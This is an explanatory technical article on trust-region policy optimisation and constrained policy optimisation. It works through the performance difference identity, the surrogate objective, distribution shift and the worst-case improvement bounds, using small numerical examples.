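# Performance loss in trust-region policy optimisation and the guarantees of constrained policy optimisation

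## What does a trust region do in reinforcement learning?

Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. TRPO improves the agent's behaviour through a long series of updates and limits how much each update may change that behaviour. The set of permitted changes is the trust region. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* and used it to train controllers for simulated robots that swim, hop and walk, and programs that play Atari games from the screen image alone.

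A trust region makes training steadier, but an update within it can still leave the agent worse off. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved a bound on how much worse one update can make the agent's performance. They used the same mathematics to derive constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm for agents that must earn reward while keeping another quantity, such as damage to the factory around a robot arm, under a set limit.

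Researchers already knew that one bad update could make a neural-network policy's performance collapse, and Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) traced such collapses to large changes in the policy in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*. Brunskill (2026) points out in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course that recovery can be hard. One reason is that the damaged policy has to collect the data for the next update.

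### States, actions and returns

At every step, the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to a new state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines a state as a complete description of the world. For example, a person might decide each evening between an early night and a late one. The state is whether the person is rested or tired that evening. After an early night the person is rested the next evening, and after a late night they are tired. A rested person enjoys a late night more than an early one (reward 3 against 2), but a tired person finds it miserable (reward 0, against 1 for an early night).

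A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the person chooses by tossing a coin every evening, so both actions have probability 0.5. In TRPO the policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, determine the probabilities.

The return J(π) is the expected sum of discounted rewards. A discount factor γ, below 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's reward is multiplied by 0.9 and the next day's by 0.81. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. This is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, a common setting. The coin-tosser's return is 16 from a rested start and 14 from a tired one, and these are the values of the two states under the policy.

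The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better it is to take action a in state s, and follow the policy afterwards, than to follow the policy from the start. For the rested coin-tosser, an early night brings a reward of 2 now and another rested evening tomorrow, so it is worth 2 + 0.9 × 16 = 16.4. The state's value is 16, so the advantage of an early night is 0.4.

| State | Early night: reward | Early night: advantage | Late night: reward | Late night: advantage |
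|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2 | +0.4 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Tired | 1 | +1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |

One more quantity completes the set. The discounted state distribution d gives the share of time a policy spends in each state, with later visits counting for less:

d(s) = (1−γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. A coin-tosser who starts rested has d = 0.55 for rested and 0.45 for tired.

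### The performance difference identity and the surrogate

Let the person now choose an early night with probability 0.6 in both states. An identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved gives the change in return exactly. With π for the old policy, π′ for the new one and d′ for the new policy's state distribution,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[A(s, a)], where s comes from d′ and a from π′.

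The advantages are those of the old policy, averaged over the states and actions of the new one. The proof uses the fact that an action's advantage equals, on average, the immediate reward plus γ times the old policy's value of the next state, minus its value of the current state. When these terms are summed with discounting along a path that the new policy takes, all the values cancel except that of the starting state. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

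In the example, the new policy has an average advantage of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the rested state and, calculated the same way, 0.28 in the tired state. It spends 0.64 of its discounted time rested and 0.36 tired. The gain is therefore 10 × (0.64 × 0.08 + 0.36 × 0.28) = 1.52, so the return rises from 16 to 17.52.

A new policy therefore cannot lower the return if its average advantage is zero or more in every state. Schulman and colleagues point out that this condition is rarely met in practice, because estimation and approximation errors typically leave some states with a negative average advantage. The effect on the return then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

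Because of that dependence, nobody optimises the identity directly. The agent has data only from the old policy, and it would have to run each candidate π′ to learn that candidate's state distribution. Differences in the actions are easier to correct for. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.6 where the old one had 0.5, the agent can weight each recorded instance of that action by the ratio 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The states have no such simple correction, because a state's frequency depends on every choice that came before it.

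The way round this is to leave the states uncorrected. The surrogate uses the old policy's states and reweights only the actions:

L(π′) = 1/(1−γ) × E[ (π′(a|s) / π(a|s)) × A(s, a) ], where s comes from d and a from π.

Every term in this formula can be estimated from data already collected. For the change from 0.5 to 0.6, the surrogate is 10 × (0.55 × 0.08 + 0.45 × 0.28) = 1.70, above the true gain of 1.52. The surrogate is too high because the new policy leads to fewer tired evenings, which are when early nights help most. For a change a tenth as large, from 0.5 to 0.51, the surrogate is 0.170 and the true gain is 0.168, so the error is about a hundred times smaller.

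This pattern is general. The surrogate and the true gain have the same value and gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the return. As Schulman and colleagues observe, this does not establish how large a step is safe. A larger step can raise the surrogate while lowering the return.

Kakade and Langford had handled this with a mixture that followed the old policy with probability 1−α and a greedier one with probability α, and they could prove an improvement for small α. Schulman and colleagues considered such mixtures unwieldy and wanted a guarantee for any policy, including neural networks, which required a general measure of how much two policies differ.

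### Measuring the distance between policies

The change in a policy's parameters is a poor measure of how much the policy itself has changed. Brunskill illustrates this with a policy that has two actions and one parameter θ. If the probability of one action is the logistic function 1/(1+e^−θ), moving θ from 0 to 2 raises that probability from 50 to 88 per cent, while moving it from 6 to 8 raises it by about a fifth of a percentage point. The effect of a parameter change also varies in neural networks. When Duan and colleagues ran REINFORCE, a basic method that follows the estimated gradient of the return, some steps changed the action probabilities a great deal even at a small learning rate.

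Trust-region methods therefore compare the action probabilities themselves. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the old policy assigns two actions probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the new one assigns (0.6, 0.4), the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

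KL(π′‖π) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Unlike total variation, it depends on the order of the distributions, though swapping them here changes the value only slightly, to KL(π‖π′) = 0.0204.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

In the example, the right-hand side is √(0.0201/2) ≈ 0.1003, just above the true distance of 0.1. The proofs about returns use total variation, whereas TRPO limits KL. The inequality connects the two because it means that a cap on KL also caps total variation. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction because total variation is symmetric. It therefore applies both when the old policy comes first, as in Schulman and colleagues' work, and when the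 new policy comes first, as in Achiam and colleagues' work.

### The TRPO update

With these pieces, one TRPO update solves the following problem:

maximise L(π′) subject to E[KL(π′‖π)] ≤ δ, where the average runs over states from d.

The user chooses δ, the size of the trust region. Schulman and colleagues set it to 0.01 in all their robot experiments, and that is also the default value in OpenAI's guide to implementing the algorithm, *Trust Region Policy Optimization*.

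For the coin-tosser, jumping to 0.6 in both states gives an average KL of 0.02, so δ = 0.01 rules it out. Under the best permitted policy, the coin-tosser has an early night on roughly 53 per cent of rested evenings and 60 per cent of tired ones. Most of the permitted KL is used in the tired state, where the advantages are larger. The surrogate gain is about 1.4, and the true gain is about 1.3.

With a neural network, TRPO solves the problem approximately. It treats the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic in the parameters, computes a step, and then shortens the step until the measured KL is within δ and the surrogate has improved. This last check is useful. Duan and colleagues compared TRPO with a method that moves in the same direction but omits the check. On a simulated swimming robot, that method did best with a KL limit of 0.05, while TRPO did best with 0.1 and learned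 slightly faster.

The update differs in two respects from the one that Schulman and colleagues could prove safe. Their theorem concerns a penalty:

maximise L(π′) − C × (largest KL in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage. An agent that solves this problem exactly at every update, with exact advantages, never sees its return fall. The price is speed. In the sleep example ε is 1.4 and C is 504, and the best step raises the probability of an early night from 50 to about 50.8 per cent. A hard limit of δ = 0.01 would allow about 57 per cent in both states. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1−γ)² is a hundred times larger again.

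A smaller C would permit larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a value that worked reliably. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced a simpler successor to TRPO, adds that a good value for one problem may be wrong for another, or for a later stage of the same training run. A hard limit avoids this difficulty because δ directly limits the size of the policy change, whatever the scale of the rewards.

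The 2015 experiments support this choice. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, a closely related method that uses a fixed penalty coefficient. They tried step sizes in factors of three and kept the best. TRPO solved all four tasks, while the natural policy gradient did well on balancing a pole and swimming but produced no hopping or walking gait that moved forward.

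TRPO also departs from the theorem by limiting the average KL across states instead of the largest KL in any state. Limiting the largest would require a separate constraint for every state the agent might encounter, which is far too many to handle. Schulman and colleagues replaced these with a single constraint on the average, which the agent can estimate from the states it has visited, and they call this a heuristic. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that it does not enforce the original condition. In the sleep example, the TRPO step has an average KL of 0.01, which meets the limit, but a KL of about 0.02 in the tired state, which is twice the limit.

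There is little direct evidence that the swap is harmless. Schulman and colleagues could run the maximum-KL version only on the pole-balancing task, with a policy of six parameters. It learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO but otherwise behaved much the same, which is weak evidence about networks with thousands of parameters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up the stricter condition again, defining the trust region for training language models as a limit on the largest total variation in any state.

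To allow steps large enough to be useful, TRPO therefore uses an update that the proof of steady improvement doesn't cover. Its average-KL limit had no guarantee until Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that depends on the average KL instead of the maximum.

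## Why can an update that looks like an improvement lower the return?

An update can lower the return even when the agent knows every advantage exactly and has unlimited data. This happens because the new policy visits different states from the old one, while the surrogate still weights states by how often the old policy visits them. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Errors in estimated advantages can also lead to a lower return.

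Achiam and colleagues point out that the old policy always lies inside TRPO's trust region and has a surrogate of zero, so the best policy in the region has a surrogate of at least zero. The predicted change in return from an exact update is therefore never negative. If the return falls after such an update, the whole fall comes from the gap between the surrogate and the true gain.

### A two-state example

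Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move between A and a second state, B. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Probability | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | p | 1 | B |
| A | stay | 1−p | 0 | A |
| B | good | 1−q | 0 | A |
| B | bad | q | −10 | A |

Writing V(A) and V(B) for the values of the two states,

V(A) = p × (1 + 0.9 V(B)) + (1−p) × 0.9 V(A)

V(B) = −10q + 0.9 V(A)

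Substituting the second equation into the first gives the return from A:

J = p(1−9q) / (0.1 × (1+0.9p))

The factor 1−9q is the expected discounted reward from one trip to B. The agent earns 1 for going and loses 10q on average one step later, which discounting reduces to 9q. A trip is therefore worthwhile only if q is below one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

The policy has a single parameter, t, which sets both probabilities:

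p = 0.01 + 0.015t and q = 0.01 + 0.12t

This is a small version of a neural network, in which changing one weight can change the action probabilities in many states. The old policy has t = 0, so it leaves A 1 per cent of the time and chooses the bad action in B 1 per cent of the time. A trip is worth 0.91, and the return is 0.090.

Under the old policy, going has an advantage of 0.893 and staying has one of −0.009, a difference of 0.902. In B, the good action has an advantage of 0.1 and the bad action −9.9, a difference of 10. The old policy spends 99.1 per cent of its discounted time in A and 0.9 per cent in B. The surrogate gain is therefore

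L = 10 × (0.991 × 0.015t × 0.902 − 0.0089 × 0.12t × 10) = 0.134t − 0.107t = 0.027t

The gain in A slightly outweighs the loss in B. The surrogate rises linearly with t, so TRPO always moves to the edge of its trust region, which is at a t of about 1 when δ = 0.01. The new policy goes from A 2.5 per cent of the time and chooses the bad action in B 13 per cent of the time, so a trip is now worth 1 − 9 × 0.13 = −0.17. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.027, but the return falls by 0.132, from 0.090 to −0.042.

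TRPO's final check would not stop this step, because the average KL is within the limit and the surrogate has improved. A smaller trust region would have helped:

| t | Average KL | Surrogate gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00016 | +0.0027 | +0.0011 |
| 0.17 | 0.0004 | +0.0046 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0030 | +0.0135 | −0.026 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | +0.027 | −0.132 |

When δ is about 0.00016, TRPO stops at t = 0.1 and the return rises by 0.001, which is close to the largest possible gain. Any step beyond a t of about 0.17 lowers the return. The usual δ of 0.01 is more than twenty times too large for this problem, but neither the surrogate nor the KL shows this.

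These figures use the KL divergence with the new policy first, as Achiam and colleagues do. With the old policy first, as Schulman and colleagues write it, a limit of 0.01 allows a t of about 1.3, and the loss grows to about 0.23.

### What the surrogate leaves out

Most of the damage comes from making the two changes together. If p alone rose to 0.025, the return would rise by 0.132, because each trip would still be worth 0.91. If q alone rose to 0.13, the return would fall by 0.107, because the agent would still rarely be in B. These effects add up to a gain of 0.025, close to the surrogate's 0.027. But when both probabilities rise, the agent visits B about two and a half times as often and behaves much worse there.

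The size of the error follows from subtracting the surrogate from the performance difference identity:

true gain − surrogate gain = 1/(1−γ) × Σ [d′(s) − d(s)] × Ā(s)

The sum is over all states, and Ā(s) is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s. In the example, B's share of the discounted time rises from 0.0089 to 0.0220, and the new policy's average advantage there is −0.12 × 10 = −1.2. State B therefore contributes 10 × 0.0131 × (−1.2) = −0.157 to the error. State A contributes −0.002, for a total of −0.159, which is the full difference between the predicted gain and the actual loss.

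Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, gives an exact expression for the shift in visits:

d′ − d = γ × (I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …) × (P′ − P) × d

Here P and P′ are the matrices of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the old and new policies, and I is the identity matrix. The formula reads from right to left. The agent starts from the states that the old policy visits, its changed actions send it to different next states, and the series carries this difference through all later steps. In the example, the extra trips initially add 0.9 × 0.991 × 0.015 = 0.0134 to B's share, and the later steps reduce this to 0.0131.

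The formula for the error also shows why small steps are safe. When the two policies are the same, the shift in visits is zero, and so is the average advantage, because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state. As the policies move apart, both quantities grow roughly in proportion to the step, so their product grows with its square. In the example, the error is about 0.16t² and the surrogate gain is 0.027t, so the gain is larger until t reaches about 0.17.

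Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) had proved a closely related result, the policy gradient theorem, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. The theorem gives a formula for the gradient of the return that contains no term for the change in the state distribution. Different actions lead to different states, but the advantage of an action already includes the value of those states, assuming the agent follows the old policy from then on. The surrogate therefore includes the consequences of reaching B more often, but it calculates them for an agent that chooses the bad action there only 1 per cent of the time.

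Later authors give similar conditions for trusting the surrogate. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, the old policy's action values give a good estimate of a new policy's performance when the two policies lead to similar state distributions. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the surrogate as reliable only while the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data. But even a small shift can do harm. In the example, a shift of just 1.3 per cent of the agent's time turns a gain into a loss, because the new policy's behaviour in B lowers the return so much.

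### Counting disagreements

Schulman and colleagues explain the same error another way in their paper's appendix. They imagine two agents, one following each policy, that choose their actions using the same random numbers, which is called a coupling.

In state A of the example, suppose both agents use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The old policy goes if the number is below 0.01, and the new one goes if it is below 0.025. They choose differently only when the number falls between these values, which happens 1.5 per cent of the time. In B, they differ 12 per cent of the time. More generally, if the total variation distance between two policies is at most α in every state, a coupling exists in which they disagree with probability at most α in any given state.

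The two agents visit the same states until they first disagree. The surrogate correctly includes the advantage of the new policy's action at that disagreement, but leaves out the advantages at any later ones. The error therefore comes only from runs with two or more disagreements.

In the example, the first disagreement happens when the new policy goes to B and the old one would have stayed. The surrogate uses the value of this trip under the old policy, which is 0.91. In B, however, the new policy has a 12 per cent chance of choosing the bad action where the old policy would have chosen the good one. This second disagreement reduces the reward by 10 and comes one step later, so it lowers the average value of a trip by 0.9 × 0.12 × 10 = 1.08. The true value of a trip under the new policy is therefore 0.91 − 1.08 = −0.17.

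The limit on the error also grows with the length of the task. The probability that the policies have disagreed at least once in the first t steps is at most 1 − (1−α)^t, or about tα when this is small. The new policy's average advantage at any step is at most 2α times the largest advantage. Multiplying these two limits gives a limit on the error that grows with α² and with t. Halving the difference between the policies therefore cuts this limit to about a quarter, but a longer task allows more time for a second disagreement.

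The same thing happens in language models, where the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in probability at an early token compounds through the rest of the response. They write the surrogate's error as a sum over positions in the text. Each term compares the new policy's average advantage on preceding text generated by the old policy with its average on preceding text generated by the new one.

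### Why the trust region misses the change in B

At t = 1, the KL divergence is 0.008 in state A and 0.22 in state B, about 28 times as large. But B has only 0.9 per cent of the weight in the average, so it contributes only 0.002 to an average KL of 0.0099, and the limit of 0.01 does little to restrain the change in B. The trust region has the same weakness as the surrogate, since both weight each state by how often the old policy visited it.

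A limit on the largest KL in any state would have worked better. With this limit at 0.01, the update would stop at a t of about 0.14, where the return still rises by about 0.0006. But 0.01 is not a safe value in general, because a larger penalty in B would move the point at which gains turn into losses.

Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the expected KL, summed over a whole response, can guarantee a limit on the largest KL at a single token. Their proof uses two policies that differ only after one particular piece of text, where the KL is 1. If that text appears with probability p, the expected total is also p. Making the text rarer brings the expected total arbitrarily close to zero, while the largest KL stays at 1. State B is a milder case of the same problem.

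The loss in the example depends on the shared parameter as well as the rarely visited state. Because p and q share a parameter, the agent can only go to B more often by behaving worse there. If p and q had separate parameters, TRPO would raise p and lower q, because the bad action has a large negative advantage. With the same δ of 0.01, it would raise p to about 0.027 and reduce q almost to zero. The return would rise from 0.090 to about 0.26, even though the agent would visit B more than twice as often.

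*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that a natural policy gradient update cannot lower the return, however large the step, if every action in every state has its own parameter and the advantages are exact. Each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(ηA/(1−γ)), where η is the step size and A is the advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This moves probability towards better actions, so the average advantage is not negative in any state. By the performance difference identity, the return therefore cannot fall, whatever states the new policy visits. An exact TRPO update has the same form if each state has its own parameters and the KL divergence puts the new policy first.

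For an exact update, distribution shift lowers the return only when the new policy is worse than the old one in some states. This can happen with a neural network because its weights affect many states at once, so an update can improve behaviour in a common state while worsening it in a rare one. The update looks like an improvement when states are weighted by how often the old policy visits them, but it can lower the return if the improved behaviour in the common state also makes the rare state more common.

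### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford gave the first remedy with a provable step size, thirteen years before TRPO. They wanted to fix a problem with greedy updates, in which the agent switches entirely to the actions that look best under its current value estimates. If those estimates are wrong by at most e, the value of a state can fall by as much as 2γe/(1−γ), which is 18e when γ = 0.9.

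The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* attribute the failure to an abrupt change in distribution. An agent fits its advantage estimates to the states that its current policy visits. A greedy update can take it to states where those estimates are poor. When it fits new estimates there, the next update can take it back, and the agent may alternate between two policies without improving.

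Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, avoids such jumps by mixing the two policies, with a probability α of following the greedy one at each step. The greedy policy need not be better in every state. It only has to have a positive average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, which Kakade and Langford call the policy advantage and write 𝔸. They prove that

J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1−γ) × (𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α)))

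where ε is the size of the greedy policy's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. The first term is the gain according to the surrogate. The second allows for the shift in visited states, and for small α it shrinks with α².

The proof is based on the number of times the agent has followed the greedy policy. The probability that it has not yet done so after t steps is (1−α)^t, and until then it visits states exactly as the old policy would. Schulman and colleagues adapted this argument for their coupling proof by counting disagreements between two policies instead of switches to the greedy one. According to the lecture slides, the absolute changes in the share of time spent in each state add up to at most 2γα/(1−γ), which is 0.18 when γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01.

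The theorem leads to a definite step size. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then

α = (1−γ)²𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least (1−γ)𝔸²/(8R)

For example, with γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a policy advantage of 1, α is 0.0025 and the return rises by at least 0.0125. The highest possible return is 10, so the guaranteed progress is slow.

The two-state example shows how conservative the theorem can be. Because p and q change in proportion to t, mixing the policies at t = 0 and t = 1 with weight α gives exactly the policy at t = α. A mixture with α = 0.1 would therefore raise the return by 0.001, and any smaller positive α, or a larger one up to about 0.17, would also raise it. The theorem guarantees an improvement only for α below about 0.000125. Kakade and Langford report that their bound is exact for every α in some two-state problem, so no general formula using the same quantities could give a tighter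 bound.

The full algorithm repeats this update until the estimated policy advantage becomes too small. Kakade and Langford also bound the number of updates. They multiply all values by 1−γ, so that the return lies between 0 and R, and assume that the greedy policy's advantage is always within some error e of the best available. Each update then raises the scaled return by at least e²/(72R). Since the scaled return cannot exceed R, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/e² updates, which is 7,200 for R = 1 and e = 0.1. The guarantee holds with high probability when the agent estimates the policy advantage from enough samples.

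The policy can still be far from optimal when the updates stop. A small policy advantage means that little improvement is available in the states the agent visits now, but a much better policy may spend its time in other states. In the two-state example, the best policy always goes and never chooses the bad action. It has a return of 5.26 and spends 47 per cent of its time in B, about 53 times the old policy's share. Kakade and Langford's bound on the remaining gap includes this kind of ratio.

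Small steps don't solve this second problem. In another two-state example, Kakade and Langford followed the gradient of the average reward with infinitesimally small steps. As the agent learned to stay in one state, the share of time it spent in the other fell from 20 per cent to as little as one ten-millionth. It then had almost no chance to learn what to do there, and progress stalled for a long time. Their remedy was to start training episodes in a wide range of states, which requires a simulator or another way to restart the agent in states the designer chooses.

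The guarantee has been hard to extend to neural networks. A mixture of two networks with the same design is generally not a network of that design, so an agent would have to keep the earlier policies and choose among them at random. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that conservative policy iteration and its extension, safe policy iteration, still lacked versions for function approximators, such as neural networks, that guaranteed improvement at every step. Schulman and colleagues' theorem removes the need for mixtures by replacing α with the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

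## How much can one update lose in the worst case?

An exact trust-region update changes the return by no less than

−√(2δ) × γε/(1−γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. This is Proposition 1 of Achiam and colleagues' 2017 paper. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it comes to about −12.7ε. Unlike Schulman and colleagues' earlier theorem, Proposition 1 applies to the average-KL limit that TRPO enforces.

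### Schulman's theorem

Let α be the largest total variation distance between two policies in any state, and let A_max be the largest absolute advantage of any single action. Schulman and colleagues proved that

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − 4γA_max α²/(1−γ)²

The coupling argument supplies most of the proof. The surrogate can be wrong at step t only if the two coupled agents have already disagreed, which has a probability of at most 1 − (1−α)^t. They may then be in different states, where the new policy's average advantages differ by at most 4αA_max, because each lies between −2αA_max and 2αA_max. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αA_max × (1 − (1−α)^t), and the discounted sum over all steps is

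4γA_max α² / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α)))

Replacing 1−γ(1−α) with the smaller number 1−γ gives the theorem. In the two-state example at t = 1, this replacement raises the penalty from about 25 to 51.

A second proof in the same paper uses matrices. If Δ is the difference between the two policies' transition matrices, the new return equals the old return, plus a term containing Δ once, plus a remainder containing Δ twice. The term with one Δ equals the surrogate gain. Each Δ in the remainder contributes a factor of at most 2α, and together they give the 4α². The two Δs correspond to the two disagreements in the coupling proof.

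Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues published a similar bound in 2013, in the original conference version of *Safe Policy Iteration*. Their bound also combined an expected advantage with a penalty on the largest policy change in any state. Achiam objects that an agent can't evaluate such a penalty without knowing all the states, and that it may make updates far too cautious in a large state space.

The maximum also leaves TRPO without a guarantee, because a limit on average KL does not limit α.

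### Replacing the maximum with an average

Achiam removed the maximum from the distance between policies in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, a theoretical note from February 2016. The 2017 paper repeats the argument and adds a matching upper bound, which it later applies to costs. Both start from the exact formula for the surrogate's error:

true gain − surrogate gain = 1/(1−γ) × Σ [d′(s) − d(s)] × Ā(s)

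The sum multiplies two lists of numbers, entry by entry. One list holds the shift in visits to each state and the other holds the new policy's average advantage there. Hölder's inequality limits a sum of this kind. In the version that Achiam uses, the sum is at most the total of the absolute values in one list times the largest absolute value in the other:

|error| ≤ 1/(1−γ) × ‖d′ − d‖₁ × ε

Here ‖d′ − d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute shifts over all states. In the two-state example at t = 1, the agent spends 0.0131 less of its discounted time in A and 0.0131 more in B, a total shift of 0.0262. The average advantages are 0.0135 in A and −1.2 in B, so ε is 1.2. The limit on the error is 10 × 0.0262 × 1.2 = 0.314, about twice the true error of 0.159. It is this much larger because the inequality multiplies both shifts by 1.2, although the shift in A adds almost nothing to the true error.

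Achiam suggests that other versions of Hölder's inequality may lead to useful bounds. For instance, measuring both lists by their Euclidean length would give 0.222 here, but the next step would then need a Euclidean limit on the shift. The 2021 journal version of *Safe Policy Iteration*, by Metelli and colleagues, avoids the doubling by replacing ε with half the gap between the highest and lowest average advantages.

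The shift itself still depends on d′, which the agent doesn't know before it runs the new policy. To limit it, Achiam uses the exact expression

d′ − d = γ × (I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …) × (P′ − P) × d

and takes the factors from right to left. In a given state s, the change in the probabilities of the next states comes entirely from the change in action probabilities. Its absolute values therefore add up to at most Σ|π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|, which is twice the total variation distance in that state. Weighting the states by d gives at most 2 × E[TV], where TV is the total variation distance in a state and the average runs over the old policy's states.

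The series then carries this disturbance forward in time. Multiplying by P′ moves the disturbance between states but cannot increase its total size, so the series enlarges it by at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Putting the factors together,

‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) × E[TV]

Achiam believed this lemma was new. The limit contains an average because the expression multiplies P′ − P by d, so a change in a rarely visited state has little effect. If the maximum α replaces the average, the limit becomes 2γα/(1−γ). *Muesli* (2021), which proposes another policy-optimisation algorithm, derives Schulman and colleagues' theorem from that version.

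In the two-state example, the average total variation is 0.991 × 0.015 + 0.0089 × 0.12 = 0.0159. The lemma therefore bounds the shift by 18 × 0.0159 = 0.287, about eleven times the true value of 0.0262. Nearly all of the excess comes from the factor 1/(1−γ) = 10, which covers disturbances that never fade, such as when a changed action takes the agent somewhere it cannot leave. In this example, a trip to B lasts only one step. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) identifies this same step in the derivation as the reason the bound falls to minus infinity as γ approaches 1.

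Combining the two inequalities gives the main result:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − 2γε/(1−γ)² × E[TV]

Schulman and colleagues' theorem follows from this bound. The average total variation is at most α, and ε is at most 2αA_max, so the penalty is at most 4γA_max α²/(1−γ)². In the two-state example, using α for the average total variation raises that factor from 0.0159 to 0.12, and using 2αA_max for ε raises that factor from 1.2 to 2.4. Together these substitutions make the penalty about fifteen times larger.

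Achiam's full theorem holds for any function f that assigns a number to each state, with the quantity

reward + γf(next state) − f(current state)

in place of the advantage. Choosing the old policy's values for f gives the bound above. Choosing the new policy's values would make ε zero and the bound exact, but the agent would have to evaluate every candidate policy to find them. Achiam concludes that the size of the penalty reflects how badly f matches the new policy's values. In the two-state example, the old value of B is −0.02 and the new one is −1.34, so the old values badly overrate a visit to B.

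### From total variation to KL

TRPO limits KL, so one more conversion is necessary. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2) in each state. Jensen's inequality then moves the average inside the square root, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average:

E[TV] ≤ E[√(KL/2)] ≤ √(E[KL]/2)

In the two-state example, the conversion replaces an average total variation of 0.0159 with √(E[KL]/2), which is 0.0704, more than four times as large. Jensen's inequality accounts for only about 9 per cent of the increase, and Pinsker's for the rest. Pinsker's inequality was nearly exact for the coin-tosser's change from 0.5 to 0.6, but it is much looser for rare actions. Raising a probability from 1 to 2.5 per cent is a small absolute change but a large proportional one, and KL depends on the proportion.

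### Proposition 1

The worst case for a trust-region update now takes two lines to prove:

1. The old policy is inside its own trust region and has a surrogate of zero, so the best policy in the region has L(π′) ≥ 0.
2. The average KL is at most δ, so the penalty is at most 2γε/(1−γ)² × √(δ/2) = √(2δ) × γε/(1−γ)².

The return therefore falls by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1−γ)². The 2016 note already contained this result. It put the old policy first in the KL divergence instead of the new one, but the formula is the same.

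Any step with a surrogate of at least zero and an average KL of at most δ has the same guarantee, because neither line requires the update to be the best one available. TRPO's final check tests for these two properties, but on sampled data and with estimated advantages.

The 2016 note extends the main result to estimated advantages. If the estimates are never wrong by more than c, the factor γε/(1−γ) in the penalty becomes c + γε/(1−γ). For the two-state example at t = 1, an error of up to 1 lowers the guarantee only from −15.3 to −16.7, because the allowance for distribution shift is already so large. Yet an error of that size could reverse the ranking of the two actions in A, whose advantages differ by 0.9. The extension does not cover the sampling error from averaging over a limited number of states.

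The bound in Proposition 1 contains two factors of 1/(1−γ). One turns an average error per step into a discounted total, and the other allows for a disturbance that never fades. Their product with γ is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The bound is correctly zero at γ = 0, since an agent that ignores future rewards loses nothing by ending up in different states.

The factor ε has the same units as reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, ε, the bound and any actual loss all grow tenfold.

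The bound scales with the square root of the trust-region size δ, so quartering δ halves the bound if ε stays the same. For example, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0025 reduces √(2δ) from 0.141 to 0.071. Often ε shrinks too, because a smaller step changes the agent's behaviour less. In the two-state example, stopping at t = 0.5 halves ε to 0.6 and reduces the average KL to 0.0030. With δ set to that value, the bound is −4.2, a little over a quarter of its size at t = 1. However, ε may stay large, because a small average KL still allows a large change in a rare state.

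### The bounds on the two-state example

At t = 1, where the return falls by 0.132, the bounds give the following figures.

| Bound | Size of the policy change | Advantage used | Lowest possible change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues, average total variation | 0.0159 | ε = 1.2 | −3.4 |
| Proposition 1 | δ = 0.01 | ε = 1.2 | −15.3 |
| Schulman and colleagues, largest total variation | α = 0.12 | A_max = 9.9 | −51 |
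| Schulman and colleagues, largest KL | 0.102 | A_max = 9.9 | −364 |

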